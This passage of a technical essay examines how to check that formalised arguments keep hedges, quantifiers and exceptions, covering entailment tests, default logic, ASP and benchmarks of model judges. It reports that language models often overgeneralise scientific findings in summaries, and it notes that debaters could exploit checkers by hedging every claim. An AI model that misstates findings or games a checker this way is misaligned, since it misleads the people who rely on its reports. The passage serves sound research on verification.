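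### Ways to decide whether one statement entails another

A solver can test entailment between two formulas separately in each direction. No program can settle every question of entailment in first-order logic (the logic of "for all" and "there exists"), but many are easy in practice. In the Texas study, every query took less than a second. *Rethinking and Improving Autoformalization* describes BEq, which automatically compares formal mathematical statements in both directions. But comparing formulas reveals a lost qualifier only if one of them is already known to capture the original, and someone who had such a formula would have little need to formalise the argument again.

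When one side of the entailment is prose, there is no decision procedure, meaning a method guaranteed to answer every question correctly. Such a method would need an exact statement of when the prose is true, which is what the formaliser is supposed to produce. A solver can take over if the prose is translated into a formula, but then someone or something has to judge whether the translation is right. Acar and Goldweber (2026), in *Safe Autoformalization*, accept that any autoformalisation method must trust some judgment that a formula captures a sentence. The available methods differ in who or what makes that judgment.

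An NLI classifier compares two pieces of prose, so it needs a back-translation of the formula. Amrollahi and colleagues used BART-large, a fairly small language model trained for this task on a collection of sentence pairs called MultiNLI. They ran it in both directions, with x as the premise and then with x' as the premise. Each run gives a probability of entailment and a probability of contradiction. A decision tree turns these scores into one of six categories, and the first rule that fits decides:

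| Order | Scores | Category |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contradiction is at least 0.6 in either direction | Contradiction |
| 2 | Entailment is at least 0.7 in both directions, and contradiction is below 0.2 in both | Equivalent |
| 3 | "x entails x'" scores at least 0.6, and "x' entails x" scores below 0.4 | Strengthened |
| 4 | "x' entails x" scores at least 0.6, and "x entails x'" scores below 0.4 | Weakened |
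| 5 | Entailment is at least 0.3 in both directions, and contradiction is below 0.3 in both | Related |
| 6 | Anything else | Unrelated |

The labels "Strengthened" and "Weakened" appear to be reversed. Suppose x contains an exception that x' has lost, and a good classifier scores "x entails x'" at 0.1 and "x' entails x" at 0.9, with little contradiction. Rule 4 labels this "Weakened", although x' is the stronger claim. The researchers' commentary doesn't fit the printed rules either. They say the classifier treated wordy back-translations as stricter than the statutes and so labelled them "Strengthened", but a stricter x' would entail x and fall under rule 4. The labels may be swapped, or the printed notation may list the two texts in the reverse of the usual order. Alternatively, the extra words may have narrowed the cases to which a rule applied, which can make a rule sound stricter while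 weakening it. The published code should show which explanation is right.

The researchers' main comparison doesn't depend on the answer, because they counted only "Unrelated" and "Contradiction" as drift, their term for changed meaning. That makes drift a poor measure of lost qualifiers. A dropped exception normally leaves an entailment in one direction, so even a classifier that detected the loss would tend to put the pair in a category that doesn't count. In results that Amrollahi and colleagues pooled across their repair experiments, 21.7% of the outcomes that passed the formula round trip were "Strengthened" and 10.7% were "Weakened". Some of these were probably false alarms caused by wordiness, but the drift figures don't show how many were real losses.

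The thresholds can also hide smaller losses. Entailment in NLI requires only that a hypothesis is most likely true, so a classifier might reasonably give "Ana will probably recover" a 0.75 chance of entailing "Ana will recover", and a higher score in the other direction. The decision tree would then label the pair "Equivalent". At 0.65 it would label them "Related", provided the contradiction scores were low, and the verdict would not show the direction of the change. The researchers used the categories only to analyse results afterwards and say the exact thresholds don't affect how their system behaves, but a checker that had to accept or reject hedged arguments would depend heavily on them.

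The other option is to ask a language model whether the prose entails the formula, and then whether the formula entails the prose. The model reads the formula itself, so a charitable back-translation can't hide the loss. The model can also describe a situation in which the original is true and the formal version is false, such as an immunocompromised patient who stays ill. A human can judge that situation without reading logic. Experiments are needed to show how well models and classifiers answer these questions for hedges and quantifiers.

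### When one direction is enough

Mutual entailment is a demanding standard, and Acar and Goldweber argue that many uses of a formula need entailment in only one direction. They work on security rules at Amazon Web Services, where a formula that someone will enforce must be sufficient for the intended rule, meaning that anything satisfying the formula also satisfies the rule. A formula that someone will rely on must instead be necessary, meaning that the intended rule implies the formula.

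The paper's main example is the rule "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated". A strict formula might require both a certificate exchange, which proves who is connecting, and a signed token that authorises payments. A looser formula might allow any valid credentials. Suppose the rule's author meant something in between. The company running the service can safely enforce the strict formula, although doing so may turn away some legitimate requests. A customer can safely rely on the looser formula but not the strict one, because the service might not require signed tokens.

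A formula to be enforced must pass the weakening test, and a formula to be relied on must pass the strengthening test. Acar and Goldweber apply this rule in a search among candidate formulas, with a language model judging entailments that involve prose. If the model wrongly rejects an entailment, the search may end with a formula that is stricter or looser than necessary, but still safe. Only a wrong acceptance can make the result unsafe, so their guarantee assumes that the model never accepts an entailment that doesn't hold, which nobody can prove of a language model.

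One-sided standards also help with ambiguity. "Every student read a book" could mean that every student read some book or other, or that there is one book that every student read. If the intended reading is unknown, it is safe to rely on the first, because it follows from both readings, and to enforce the second, because it entails both.

Acar and Goldweber compare the two roles to the two sides of a contract, in which one may strengthen a guarantee and weaken an assumption. The chain of entailments for arguments follows the same pattern, with premises as the assumptions and the conclusion as the guarantee. But the comparison covers only whether a proof carries over to the original, not what would be fair to the person who made the argument.

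### What fairness to the author requires

An author should not have to defend a claim they did not make. By this standard, every premise and conclusion must pass the strengthening test, and the careless drug rule fails it.

But a formaliser could always pass the strengthening test by writing formulas that are too weak. "Most patients who take the drug recover" entails "at least one patient who takes the drug recovers", so the author is committed to the weaker claim. The weaker claim gives almost no reason to expect Ana to recover, though, so a judge who saw only that claim would think the author's argument was very poor. The weakening test is therefore also needed to treat the author fairly.

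A checker that can't guarantee entailment in both directions should prioritise catching strengthened premises, because they can make a proof succeed, and then nobody has an obvious reason to return to the original. If a proof still works from weakened premises, the author has lost nothing and the premises are harder to refute. If it fails, the judge has a reason to check the original.

For the conclusion, both directions matter equally. If the formaliser strengthens it, the author has to defend more than they claimed. If the formaliser weakens it, the author may unfairly get credit against their opponent for proving the original claim when the proof supports only a weaker one. So the formal conclusion should be equivalent to the original. This ranking suits debates. In a safety warning, weakening "the drug often damages the liver" to "the drug has damaged someone's liver" could be worse than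 overstating the risk.

### Is mutual entailment enough?

Brun, in *Adequate Formalization and De Morgan's Argument*, discusses three types of criteria for whether a formula adequately formalises a sentence. The first requires the formula and the sentence to be true in the same situations, which amounts to mutual entailment. The second requires the formula's structure to correspond to the sentence's surface grammar. The third is systematicity, which roughly means treating similar sentences similarly. A formaliser that keeps "unless" in one premise and drops it from a similar one would fail the third. Brun argues that the criteria ultimately call for a procedure of formalisation, not just a test for individual formulas.

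Other criteria apply to whole arguments. According to Reinmuth (2020), most authors require that formalisation not make an incorrect argument formally correct. Some, notably Baumgartner and Lampert, also hold that it should not make a correct argument formally incorrect. Strengthening a premise or weakening a conclusion can violate the first requirement, while weakening a premise or strengthening a conclusion can violate the second.

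In *Adequate formalization*, Baumgartner and Lampert (2008) propose a necessary and sufficient criterion for adequate formalisation. They conclude from it that logic cannot be used to judge whether informal arguments are valid, and that its purpose is to make their formal structure clear. The lack of a decision procedure for prose gives this view some support. Someone has to understand the original, including its qualifiers, before they can tell whether the formula is right, so a formal proof cannot replace that understanding.

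Peregrin and Svoboda (2013), in *Criteria for logical formalization*, reply that treating formalisation as an analysis of meaning causes more problems than it solves. They prefer to judge a formula by the inferences it supports. For example, "most patients who take the drug recover" and "Ana takes the drug" do not guarantee that Ana recovers, so a formula that makes this inference valid is a bad formalisation. They describe finding a good formalisation as a search for reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their formulas and their judgments about arguments until the two fit. Judging formulas by inferences suits a checker, since people often find it easier to say whether a conclusion follows than exactly when a sentence is true.

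Both approaches have trouble with sentences that are equivalent but differ in meaning. The extreme case is mathematics, where any two theorems are provably equivalent because each can be proved without the other. Mohammad and Sheikh count a formalisation as faithful if it is provably equivalent to most of the versions competent mathematicians would accept. By this definition, a formal statement of Pythagoras's theorem would be a faithful formalisation of "there are infinitely many primes". Their system would probably avoid this mistake in practice, because it gives the prover only a few standard methods and 30 seconds for each question.

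Hedged premises are not theorems, so such extreme cases should be rare in everyday arguments, but milder ones can occur. In *Holistic Inferential Criteria of Adequate Formalization*, Reinmuth objects that the inferential criteria "allow the trivialization of equivalence", and wants criteria that keep equivalent formalisations apart when their equivalence is not trivial. Suppose an author writes, "If the infection persists, the fever persists. So if the fever has gone, the infection has gone." The premise and conclusion are equivalent, so a formaliser could write the same formula for both. Each sentence would then pass the strengthening and weakening tests, but the author's small inference would have become "A, therefore A", and a judge who read only the formal version would think the author had argued in a circle.

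## What if the formal language cannot express the qualifier?

The entailment tests can show that a formula is wrong, but sometimes the formal language has no correct one. First-order logic, the target language in much of this work, cannot express "most". A formaliser restricted to it has to strengthen the claim, weaken it or put the qualifier where the solver can't interpret it. *Draft-and-Prune* (2026) also lists modality (words such as "may" and "must"), negation and quantifier scope as hard to capture faithfully in first-order logic.

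Richer formal languages can express all the common qualifiers, but some of them define entailment differently, so an entailment check in those languages tests something different.

### "Most"

Barwise and Cooper (1981), in *Generalized quantifiers and natural language*, proved that no sentence of classical first-order logic is true exactly when most A are B. Geurts, who states the theorem precisely in *Unary quantification revisited*, takes "most" to mean "more than half", but notes that it only matters that "most" is proportional.

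A first-order formula about taking the drug and recovering cannot express "most patients recovered", because its number of quantifiers limits the group sizes it can distinguish. It can express "at least three patients recovered" by using a separate variable for each of three different patients. But suppose the formula has ten quantifiers, and compare two wards where everyone takes the drug. In one ward 11 patients recover and 10 do not, while in the other 10 recover and 11 do not. The formula is either true of both wards or false of both, even though most patients recovered in the first ward but not in the second. A formula with more quantifiers fails in the same way on larger wards.

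The second theorem shows that adding a quantifier meaning "more than half of everything" doesn't help. A formaliser might try "for most p, if Takes(p) then Recovers(p)". In a hospital of 100 people where ten take the drug and none of them recover, this is true, because the other 90 satisfy the conditional by not taking the drug. "For most p, Takes(p) and Recovers(p)" fails too, because it is false even if all ten recover. The theorem shows that no more complex formula using this quantifier works either.

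A generalised quantifier solves the problem by relating two groups directly:

> most p (Takes(p), Recovers(p))

Under Westerståhl's definition in *Generalized Quantifiers*, the formula is true when the patients who take the drug and recover outnumber those who take it and don't recover. Entailment keeps its usual meaning. For example, if most patients who take the drug recover and most of them get a headache, at least one patient does both, because two majorities of the same group must overlap. The formula rightly does not entail that Ana recovers.

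A logic strong enough to express the qualifier is usually harder to automate. First-order logic is complete, which means that a system of rules can generate every valid sentence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generalized Quantifiers* lists completeness among the properties that most stronger logics lack. Very small languages can still be complete. *Syllogistic Logic with Cardinality* gives complete rules and efficient proof search for a language with sentences such as "there are more x than y", but it treats x and y as subsets of an infinite set, whereas the patients on a hospital ward form a finite one. Proof assistants such as Lean can also count the members of finite sets, so a formaliser using one can still express "most".

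### "Probably" and "may"

One way to formalise "probably" is to set a threshold for a probability:

> P(Recovers(ana) | Takes(ana)) > 0.5

This means that Ana's chance of recovering, given that she takes the drug, is more than half. Premises of this kind entail a conclusion if every assignment of probabilities that satisfies the premises also satisfies the conclusion. The threshold is part of the translation, since the author may have meant 0.9, and a language model may apply yet another threshold to the same word.

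If Ana turns out to be immunocompromised, the formula can still be true, but we can no longer use it to judge how likely she is to recover. We now need P(Recovers(ana) | Takes(ana) and Immunocompromised(ana)), which could be far lower.

For "may", modal logic has the operator ◇, meaning "possibly":

> ◇Headache(ana)

◇Headache(ana) is true if Ana gets a headache in at least one situation that remains possible given what is known. One modal statement entails another if, however the possibilities are arranged, the second is true in every situation where the first is. So Headache(ana) entails ◇Headache(ana), as long as the actual situation counts as possible, but the reverse doesn't hold. The formal versions of "Ana may get a headache" and "Ana may not get a headache" can both be true, just as the English sentences can.

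A formaliser can imitate ◇ in first-order logic by quantifying over situations as well as patients, as in "there is a possible situation in which Ana has a headache". So when "may" disappears, it is usually because the chosen vocabulary has no way to refer to situations, not because first-order logic provably can't express the qualifier. The formaliser still has to choose the right situations, because "may" in "Ana may take the drug with food" expresses permission, not doubt.

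### A lottery with 1,000 tickets

A lottery sells 1,000 tickets and exactly one wins, so each ticket has a 0.999 chance of losing. Taking "probably" to mean a probability of at least 0.9, compare these two formulas:

> For all t, P(Loses(t)) ≥ 0.9.

> P(for all t, Loses(t)) ≥ 0.9.

The first means that each ticket will probably lose, which is true. The second means that probably every ticket will lose, which is false because one ticket has to win. They differ only in the scope of the hedge, and an English speaker could use "every ticket will probably lose" for either.

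The lottery also shows that "probably A" and "probably B" do not entail "probably both A and B". The chance that k particular tickets all lose is 1 − k/1000. This is exactly 0.9 for 100 tickets, but 0.899 for 101, which is below the threshold. In the worst case the chances of error add up, so ten claims that each have a probability of 0.9 may have no chance of all being true.

Suppose a formaliser drops "probably" from all 1,000 claims. The formal premises are then "ticket 1 loses", "ticket 2 loses" and so on, plus "one ticket wins". Together they are contradictory, and in classical logic a contradiction entails everything, so a solver could use them to prove that Ana recovers. Yet each omission looks negligible on its own, since each ticket has a 0.999 probability of losing. Passing every sentence would be reasonable for an NLI classifier that tests whether a hypothesis is "most likely true".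 A checker that works sentence by sentence therefore also needs to test whether the formal premises are jointly consistent.

The first premise of Ana's argument has the same scope ambiguity. "Most patients will probably recover" could mean that most patients each have a good chance of recovering, or that there is a good chance that most of them will. Suppose there are three patients, and it is equally likely that all three recover or that only one does, with each patient equally likely to be that one. Each patient then has a two-thirds chance of recovering, but the chance that most of them recover is only a half. If the threshold for "probably" is 0.6, the premise is true on the first reading and false on the second.

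### Generic sentences and "unless"

Generic sentences such as "birds fly" or "patients who take the drug recover" allow for exceptions without naming them, whereas an "unless" clause names one. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how artificial intelligence researchers have long used generics to express default rules, which apply unless there is an exception.

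The classical version of the drug rule required proof that Ana was not immunocompromised before anyone could conclude that she would recover. Brewka, Niemelä and Truszczyński (2007), in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning*, describe the same difficulty with the rule that professors teach unless they are abnormal. People want to conclude that Professor Jones teaches when they know only that she is a professor, and to withdraw that conclusion if she turns out to be a department chair who doesn't teach. *Nonmonotonic Reasoning* traces one early solution to a 1972 paper by Erik Sandewall, which allowed rules of the form "A and Unless B ⇒ C", where C may be concluded if A has been inferred and B cannot be.

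Reiter (1979), in *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, developed the idea into a full logic. In Reiter's notation, the generic sentence about the drug becomes:

> Takes(p) : Recovers(p) / Recovers(p)

If p takes the drug, and p's recovery is consistent with everything else accepted, then accept that p recovers. To include the exception, the formaliser adds it to the consistency condition in the middle:

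> Takes(p) : Recovers(p) and ¬Immunocompromised(p) / Recovers(p)

Learning that Ana is immunocompromised blocks the second rule immediately, but it blocks the first only if another premise implies that she won't recover. In Pollock's terms, only rebutting defeaters block the first rule, while both rebutting defeaters and undercutting ones, like this fact about Ana, block the second.

Entailment in default logic depends on extensions, which are sets of sentences that someone could reasonably accept given the facts and the defaults. An extension contains the facts, everything that follows from them, and the conclusion of every default whose conditions hold, but nothing without support. If the only fact is that Ana takes the drug, the second rule gives one extension, which contains Recovers(ana). If the formaliser adds Immunocompromised(ana), the new extension contains neither Recovers(ana)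 nor its negation.

Some sets of defaults have several extensions. In an example from Brewka and colleagues, professors normally teach, department chairs normally don't, and Jones is both. She teaches in one extension but not in the other. Sceptical entailment requires a conclusion to be in every extension, while credulous entailment requires only one, so anyone running a check has to specify which kind they are testing. Other logics, including the one used in *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025), settle such conflicts by ranking the rules. First-order default logic is also harder to automate. A theorem prover for ordinary first-order logic can eventually prove every valid entailment, but no algorithm can do the equivalent for default logic.

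Answer set programming (ASP) is a more practical relative of default logic, with efficient solvers. The drug rule in ASP is:

> recovers(P) ← takes(P), not immunocompromised(P)

Here "not" means that the program cannot derive that the patient is immunocompromised. In *LLMs as ASP Programmers*, Ishay and Lee (2026) had five language models translate problems into ASP and revise their programs using the solver's output. On a benchmark of default reasoning, average accuracy was 90.5% on sceptical questions and 81.0% on credulous ones, compared with 59.0% and 52.9% when the models answered directly. On another benchmark, where the problems specify which rules take priority, average accuracy was slightly lower with ASP than with direct answers (82.4% against 84.7%). These scores are for final answers to constructed problems. They suggest that models can formalise exceptions well when the language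 can express them, but the experiment did not test whether models can identify exceptions in ordinary arguments.

### When a new premise cancels a conclusion

Entailment with default rules is non-monotonic, so a new premise can cancel a conclusion. This upsets the two-way check, as these two ASP programs show:

> Careful: recovers(P) ← takes(P), not immunocompromised(P). takes(ana).

> Careless: recovers(P) ← takes(P). takes(ana).

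Both programs lead to the same conclusions, that Ana takes the drug and that she recovers, so a checker that compares their conclusions will miss the lost "unless". The difference appears only when someone adds immunocompromised(ana), which removes the conclusion that Ana recovers from the program with the "unless" but not from the one without it.

An answer set is a set of conclusions that an ASP program supports together. *A General Framework for Equivalences in Answer-Set Programming* (2010) calls two programs answer-set equivalent if they have the same answer sets, and strongly equivalent if their answer sets remain the same no matter what is added to both programs. A two-way check on defaults needs something closer to strong equivalence. A test that takes less computation is to add each exception mentioned in the original as a fact and check whether the two programs still have the same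 answer sets.

A chain of inferences that includes a default also may not hold from end to end. "Ana is immunocompromised and takes the drug" entails "Ana takes the drug", which by default supports "Ana recovers", but the first statement doesn't support the last. If any link in the previous section's chain from original premises to original conclusion were a default, confirming each link separately would not be enough.

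Back-translation also needs care with the word "not" in such rules, which *Can LLMs Solve ASP Problems?* (2025) renders as "there is no evidence that". The drug rule then becomes "If Ana takes the drug and there is no evidence that she is immunocompromised, she recovers". A plain "not" would make the rule look like the classical one, which can't be applied until someone rules the exception out. A strict checker might still flag the longer wording, because the original argument was about immune systems, not evidence.

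### Hedges hidden in predicate names

A formaliser limited to first-order logic can still keep the word "probably" by putting it in the name of a predicate:

> For all p, if Takes(p) then ProbablyRecovers(p). Takes(ana). Therefore ProbablyRecovers(ana).

A qualifier that appears only in a predicate's name, as in the earlier ProbablyRecoversWithinAWeek, passes a text round trip even though the name is only a label to the solver. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) points out that a formula stays logically identical when its predicates are given arbitrary new names, so the original names only hint at meaning. One of its examples is PassedSomeExam(x), which cannot represent which exam a student passed because the exam exists only in the name.

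The proof about Ana goes through because the same label appears in the premise and the conclusion. The solver can't use the meaning of "probably", so it can't derive ProbablyRecovers(ana) from Recovers(ana), and it would accept ProbablyRecovers(ana) and ProbablyDoesNotRecover(ana) together. The label keeps the author's hedge visible, but the argument is no longer defeasible.

Putting the hedge in the predicate's name also fixes its scope. With the predicate ProbablyLoses(t), a formaliser can write "for all t, ProbablyLoses(t)" but cannot write "probably, for all t, Loses(t)". If the author meant the second and the formaliser writes the first, the back-translation will be "every ticket will probably lose", which looks correct.

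Extra axioms could give the label some meaning, but they easily go wrong. For example, the plausible axiom "If Wins(t) then ProbablyWins(t)" implies that the winning ticket probably wins, although its chance was only 0.001. The axiom fails for the same reason that "the drug works" doesn't strictly entail "the drug probably works". Adding the equally plausible axiom that no ticket both probably wins and probably loses makes the description of the lottery contradictory.

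Checking the vocabulary may not help. *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (Xu, Quan and Freitas, 2026) includes a check that every symbol stands for a concept in the source or a library definition, but ProbablyRecovers would presumably pass, since the source mentions patients who will probably recover. Brunello and colleagues define a formula as representing a sentence if, given the meanings assigned to its symbols, it is true exactly when the sentence is. By that definition, the single letter Q would be perfectly faithful if a formaliser assigned it the meaning "most patients who take the drug will probably recover", but the solver could do almost nothing with it.

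A better test is to replace every predicate name with a neutral symbol and check whether anything in the formula still corresponds to the qualifier. The Texas study's naming rules would keep the qualifier out of predicate names, but a formaliser with nowhere else to put "probably" may then drop it.

### What to do when nothing fits

If the target language is fixed and cannot express the qualifier, one option is to reject every formalisation. For "most" in first-order logic this is strictly correct, since no formula built from Takes and Recovers can pass both entailment tests, and it protects the author from having to defend "all". But it doesn't distinguish a formaliser that wrote "all" from one that came as close as the language allows. Rejection can also do harm in a system that sends rejected drafts back for revision. Xu and colleagues prove that their system can turn a correct first draft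 into an incorrect final version only if a check wrongly rejects the draft. The closest available formula for "most" would be rejected every time, and each revision could make it worse.

Another option is to accept some loss, as long as the original sentence entails the formal one. "Most patients who take the drug recover" entails "if at least 100 patients take the drug, at least 51 of them recover", which first-order logic can express, though at great length. The author is therefore committed to this claim, which preserves much more of the original than "at least one patient recovers". An infinite series of such sentences would capture "most" for every finite ward, but no single sentence does. Accepting the loss makes sense when the proof doesn't depend on the exact proportion. However, losses that are tolerable individually can add up to a contradiction, as they did in the lottery.

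A third option is to carry the qualifier as an annotation outside the logic. The formula Recovers(ana) could carry the note "probably; within a week; unless immunocompromised". The judge can then see the qualifiers, a checker can compare them with the original, and nobody will mistake them for part of the proof, as they might if the qualifiers were written into a predicate name. But the solver doesn't process the notes, so the system needs a separate rule for annotating conclusions. Copying the premises' notes fails in the lottery, where 1,000 premises, each saying that one ticket loses and marked "0.999", would yield "every ticket loses", also marked "0.999". Adding up the premises' chances of error works better, since the total is 1,000 × 0.001 = 1, so the conclusion gets no guarantee. There is no equally simple rule for "suggests", and a hurried judge who sees that a proof is valid may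 not read the notes.

The checker can also abstain, which separates a bad formula from a sentence that the language or the checker can't handle. Clark and Katz built a grammar-based checker that abstains on constructions it doesn't support. Abstention also stops repair, because it reflects a limit of the evidence and not an error in the formula. (Xu and colleagues' system instead counts an undecided check as not passed.) When Clark and Katz required the checker to certify every premise and question before a solver could answer, every answer was correct, but the system answered only 25.5%, 70.2% and 56.7% of the questions on three benchmarks. A single premise that the checker rejected or abstained on could block a question.

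Those benchmarks consist largely of simple rules and facts. Hedged arguments may have a qualifier that is hard to express in first-order logic in almost every sentence, so a checker restricted to that logic would probably abstain on most of them. This would also give debaters a reason to add "probably" to every claim to avoid being checked.

For a judge who has to rely on the formal version, the best compromise is probably to annotate the premises with their qualifiers in the author's own words and abstain only on steps that depend on those qualifiers. In Ana's case, the solver could still confirm that the rule applies to patients who take the drug and that Ana takes it. The checker would not label the argument valid, and the judge would see "unless they are immunocompromised" next to the step that depends on it.

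## Do entailment judges notice hedges, quantifiers and scope?

A checker can annotate a formula with "probably", or abstain because the formula lacks it, only if it detects the word in the prose. Text round trips and entailment checks that involve prose therefore depend on how well a classifier, a language model or a human compares two statements that may differ by a single word.

Few studies have directly tested whether entailment judges notice hedges, quantifiers and scope in hedged arguments. Most of the evidence comes from short invented sentences, reports of scientific findings and answers to factual questions.

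### Classifiers that rely on shared words

Researchers train NLI classifiers on sentence pairs that people have labelled. In many of the pairs labelled as entailments, the second sentence reuses words from the first, so a classifier can learn to rely on this overlap instead of the meaning. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) tested for this with pairs that share their words but are not entailments, such as "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor". Classifiers trained on the MultiNLI collection, as the Texas study's classifier was, wrongly accepted most of these pairs as entailments.

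A dropped qualifier creates this kind of pair. Every word of "Patients who take the drug recover" appears, in the same order, in "Patients who take the drug recover unless they are immunocompromised". A classifier that relies on overlap will wrongly conclude that the original, longer sentence entails the shortened one. It will probably also conclude, correctly, that the shortened sentence entails the original, so the two will look equivalent. McCoy and colleagues also included conditionals, where the pairs match what a formaliser produces when it loses an "if". For example, "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not entail "The artist slept".

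NLI models also made mistakes with quantifiers. "Everyone on the ward recovered" entails "every child on the ward recovered", which is about a smaller group, but "someone on the ward recovered" does not entail "some child on the ward recovered". Logicians call this behaviour monotonicity. *Can neural networks understand monotonicity reasoning?* (Yanaka et al., 2019) found that the best NLI models of the time scored under 55% on a test of monotonicity, and did especially badly when the inference ran from general to specific. Such a model would have trouble with the regulator's rule from earlier, where dropping "probably" from the "if" part weakened the rule. *Generalized Quantifiers as a Source of Error in Multilingual NLU Benchmarks* (Cui, Hershcovich and Søgaard, 2022) also linked quantifiers to lower scores on standard tests.

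These results no longer describe the best language models. They still matter for small classifiers, which take little compute to run and are still used as checkers.

### "Probably", "might" and "must" in newer models

The most relevant recent test is in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, July 2026), which gave 29 models yes-or-no questions about short, invented premises. In one prompt, the premise was that Savir would probably be at a party, and the question was whether that was certain. The 14,320 prompts covered ten valid patterns of inference and three invalid ones. The researchers varied the names, the activity and the wording of the question, none of which should affect the answer.

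Many models were biased towards "yes" or towards "no", which overall accuracy can hide. Hasan and colleagues therefore calculated each model's accuracy separately for questions where "yes" was right and questions where "no" was right, and took the lower of the two. A model that always gives the same answer scores 0, and one that guesses at random scores 0.5. Only 9 of the 29 models scored above 0.5. Gemma 4 31B scored highest, at 0.675, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.570.

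Those scores make the models look worse as checkers than they would be in practice, because half the questions were negated ("Is it false that...?") and a checker has no need to ask those. On the plain questions alone, 10 models beat 0.5, and some did very well:

| Model | Invalid inferences accepted | Valid inferences rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 2% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13% | 11% |
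| GPT-5.4-mini | 11% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35% | 1% |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 97% | 0% |

In a strengthening test, accepting an invalid inference would count as a miss and rejecting a valid one as a false alarm. Sonnet 4.6 would rarely reject a faithful formalisation but would pass many that claim too much. GPT-5.4-mini would catch more of those but would also reject a third of the faithful ones. Qwen 3 0.6B would be useless because it answers "yes" to nearly everything.

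The size of the strengthening matters too. Over plain and negated questions together, the models averaged 68.3% accuracy on whether "probably" implies "certain", and 44.7% on whether "might" implies "probably". The gaps that Hasan and colleagues report between the two kinds of question imply that, when asked plainly, the models rejected the first inference about 85% of the time but the second only about half the time. A checker could therefore be fairly good at noticing when "probably" becomes "certainly" and still miss a change from "may" to "probably".

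Even the 85% may be too high for formalised arguments. The word "certain" in the question makes the contrast with "probably" easier to notice. A formaliser that drops a hedge usually writes just Recovers(ana), which a back-translator turns into "Ana recovers", without "certain". The benchmark has no questions of that form, and the bare statement looks much more like a harmless abridgement.

The wording of the question also made a large difference. Average accuracy across all the models was 67.7% with "Does it follow that...?" and 29.2% with "Does it not follow that...?". Sonnet 4.6 scored 78.5% when a question used "incorrect" or "invalid", but 17.5% when it used "not correct" or "not valid". The researchers acknowledge that this is partly because "Is it not correct that...?" can sound like a request for agreement in English. The plain form, "Does it follow that...?", is therefore the better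 choice for a checker.

The best current checkers would probably do better, because Hasan and colleagues switched off step-by-step reasoning where they could and set it to the lowest level in the GPT-oss models, and stronger models have since come out. But the test sentences were about as simple as hedged sentences get. A checker that confuses "might" with "probably" in two short sentences about a party is unlikely to do better with a long technical paragraph, such as one about liver function.

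### Exaggerated science

Science communication researchers were comparing pairs of texts for lost qualifiers before language models were common. *Semi-Supervised Exaggeration Detection of Health Science Press Releases* (Wright and Augenstein, 2021) pairs sentences from press releases with sentences from the papers they reported. Experts had graded the strength of each claim, placing correlation below "may cause" and "may cause" below "causes". A press release exaggerates if its claim has a higher grade than the paper's. Wright and Augenstein trained models to compare the two sentences directly, and also to grade each sentence separately and compare the grades.

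Grading the two sentences separately is attractive for checking formalisations, because the checker can't be misled by the words they share. But a scale of causal strength leaves out most other qualifiers. It doesn't distinguish "the drug cures most patients" from "the drug cures all patients", since both are plain causal claims.

A checker that counts hedging words like "may" and "suggests" would also miss limits that writers express in other ways, such as by mentioning a small sample or a special population. Pei and Jurgens (2021), in *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications*, collected human ratings of certainty for 2,167 scientific findings and showed that hedges only partly explained the ratings.

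Language models often remove such limits themselves. Peters and Chin-Yee's 2025 study, *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Most of the models generalised more broadly than the originals, even when instructed to be accurate. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B did so in 26% to 73% of cases. The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in human-written ones. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones, though all the models tested are now at least a year old.

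These are error rates for writing, and miss rates for checking may differ. A model might drop "in this sample" when it summarises a paper and still flag the omission when given both texts. But if it dropped the phrase because it treats such qualifiers as unimportant, it may well treat the loss as unimportant when checking too.

### How judges treat hedged text

A judge can notice a hedge and still respond to it badly. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced EMBER, a benchmark that tests whether hedging an answer changes the judge's verdict. Each judge saw a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and decided whether the candidate was correct. Some candidates had an added phrase, such as "I'm not sure", that didn't change the answer itself.

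GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of one set of correct answers when they were unhedged, but only 73.7% when they were hedged. For Llama 3 8B, the rate fell from 95.0% to 47.8%. GPT-4-turbo instead accepted slightly more of the hedged answers. In a separate experiment, a Llama 3 70B judge preferred the stronger of two models 58.6% of the time, but only 22.8% of the time once that model's answers were hedged. Human judges' accuracy barely changed on a sample of 100 questions, at 87.3% without hedges and 87.0% with them.

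All five of these judges are old, and larger models were generally less affected, so the penalty for hedged text may have shrunk. If it persists, it could distort a debate by favouring the debater whose formaliser dropped "probably". Debaters would then gain from careless formalisation of their own arguments.

EMBER's standard is also wrong for a faithfulness checker. An ideal EMBER judge gives the same verdict with and without the hedge, because it assesses only whether the answer is factually right. A faithfulness checker comparing "Ana will probably recover" with "Ana will recover" has to take the hedge into account. Training a judge to ignore hedges so that it treats honest answers fairly could therefore make it a worse checker.

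M-GATE, the round-trip translation benchmark described earlier, is closer to the checker's task because its judges compare two English sentences. On 300 such pairs, the average score from three small language models correlated at 0.78 with the average score from three professional linguists. The models also agreed with one another more closely than the linguists did. While developing the test, Burkert and colleagues found that quantifier scope and the strength of words like "must" survived translation almost perfectly.

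That finding may mean that the translations preserved scope, or that the judges failed to notice when they didn't. The second is possible because a sentence with "minor loss of detail or nuance" still scores 4 out of 5, and a judge could easily treat a missing "probably" as a minor loss of nuance. A good correlation over whole sentences doesn't rule this out, since most of the variation between sentences has nothing to do with qualifiers.

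The judges did notice some subtle omissions. When "she dismissed his concerns" came back as "the concerns were dismissed", they marked it down because the translation no longer showed who had dismissed them. This weakens the claim, so an entailment check should catch it too. But for nearly every sentence, Burkert and colleagues had given the judges a written account of the meaning the translation had to preserve, including hedges and implications. A checker with such an account of Ana's argument would probably also find the missing "unless", but someone would first have to read the original carefully enough to write it.

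### From numbers to words and back

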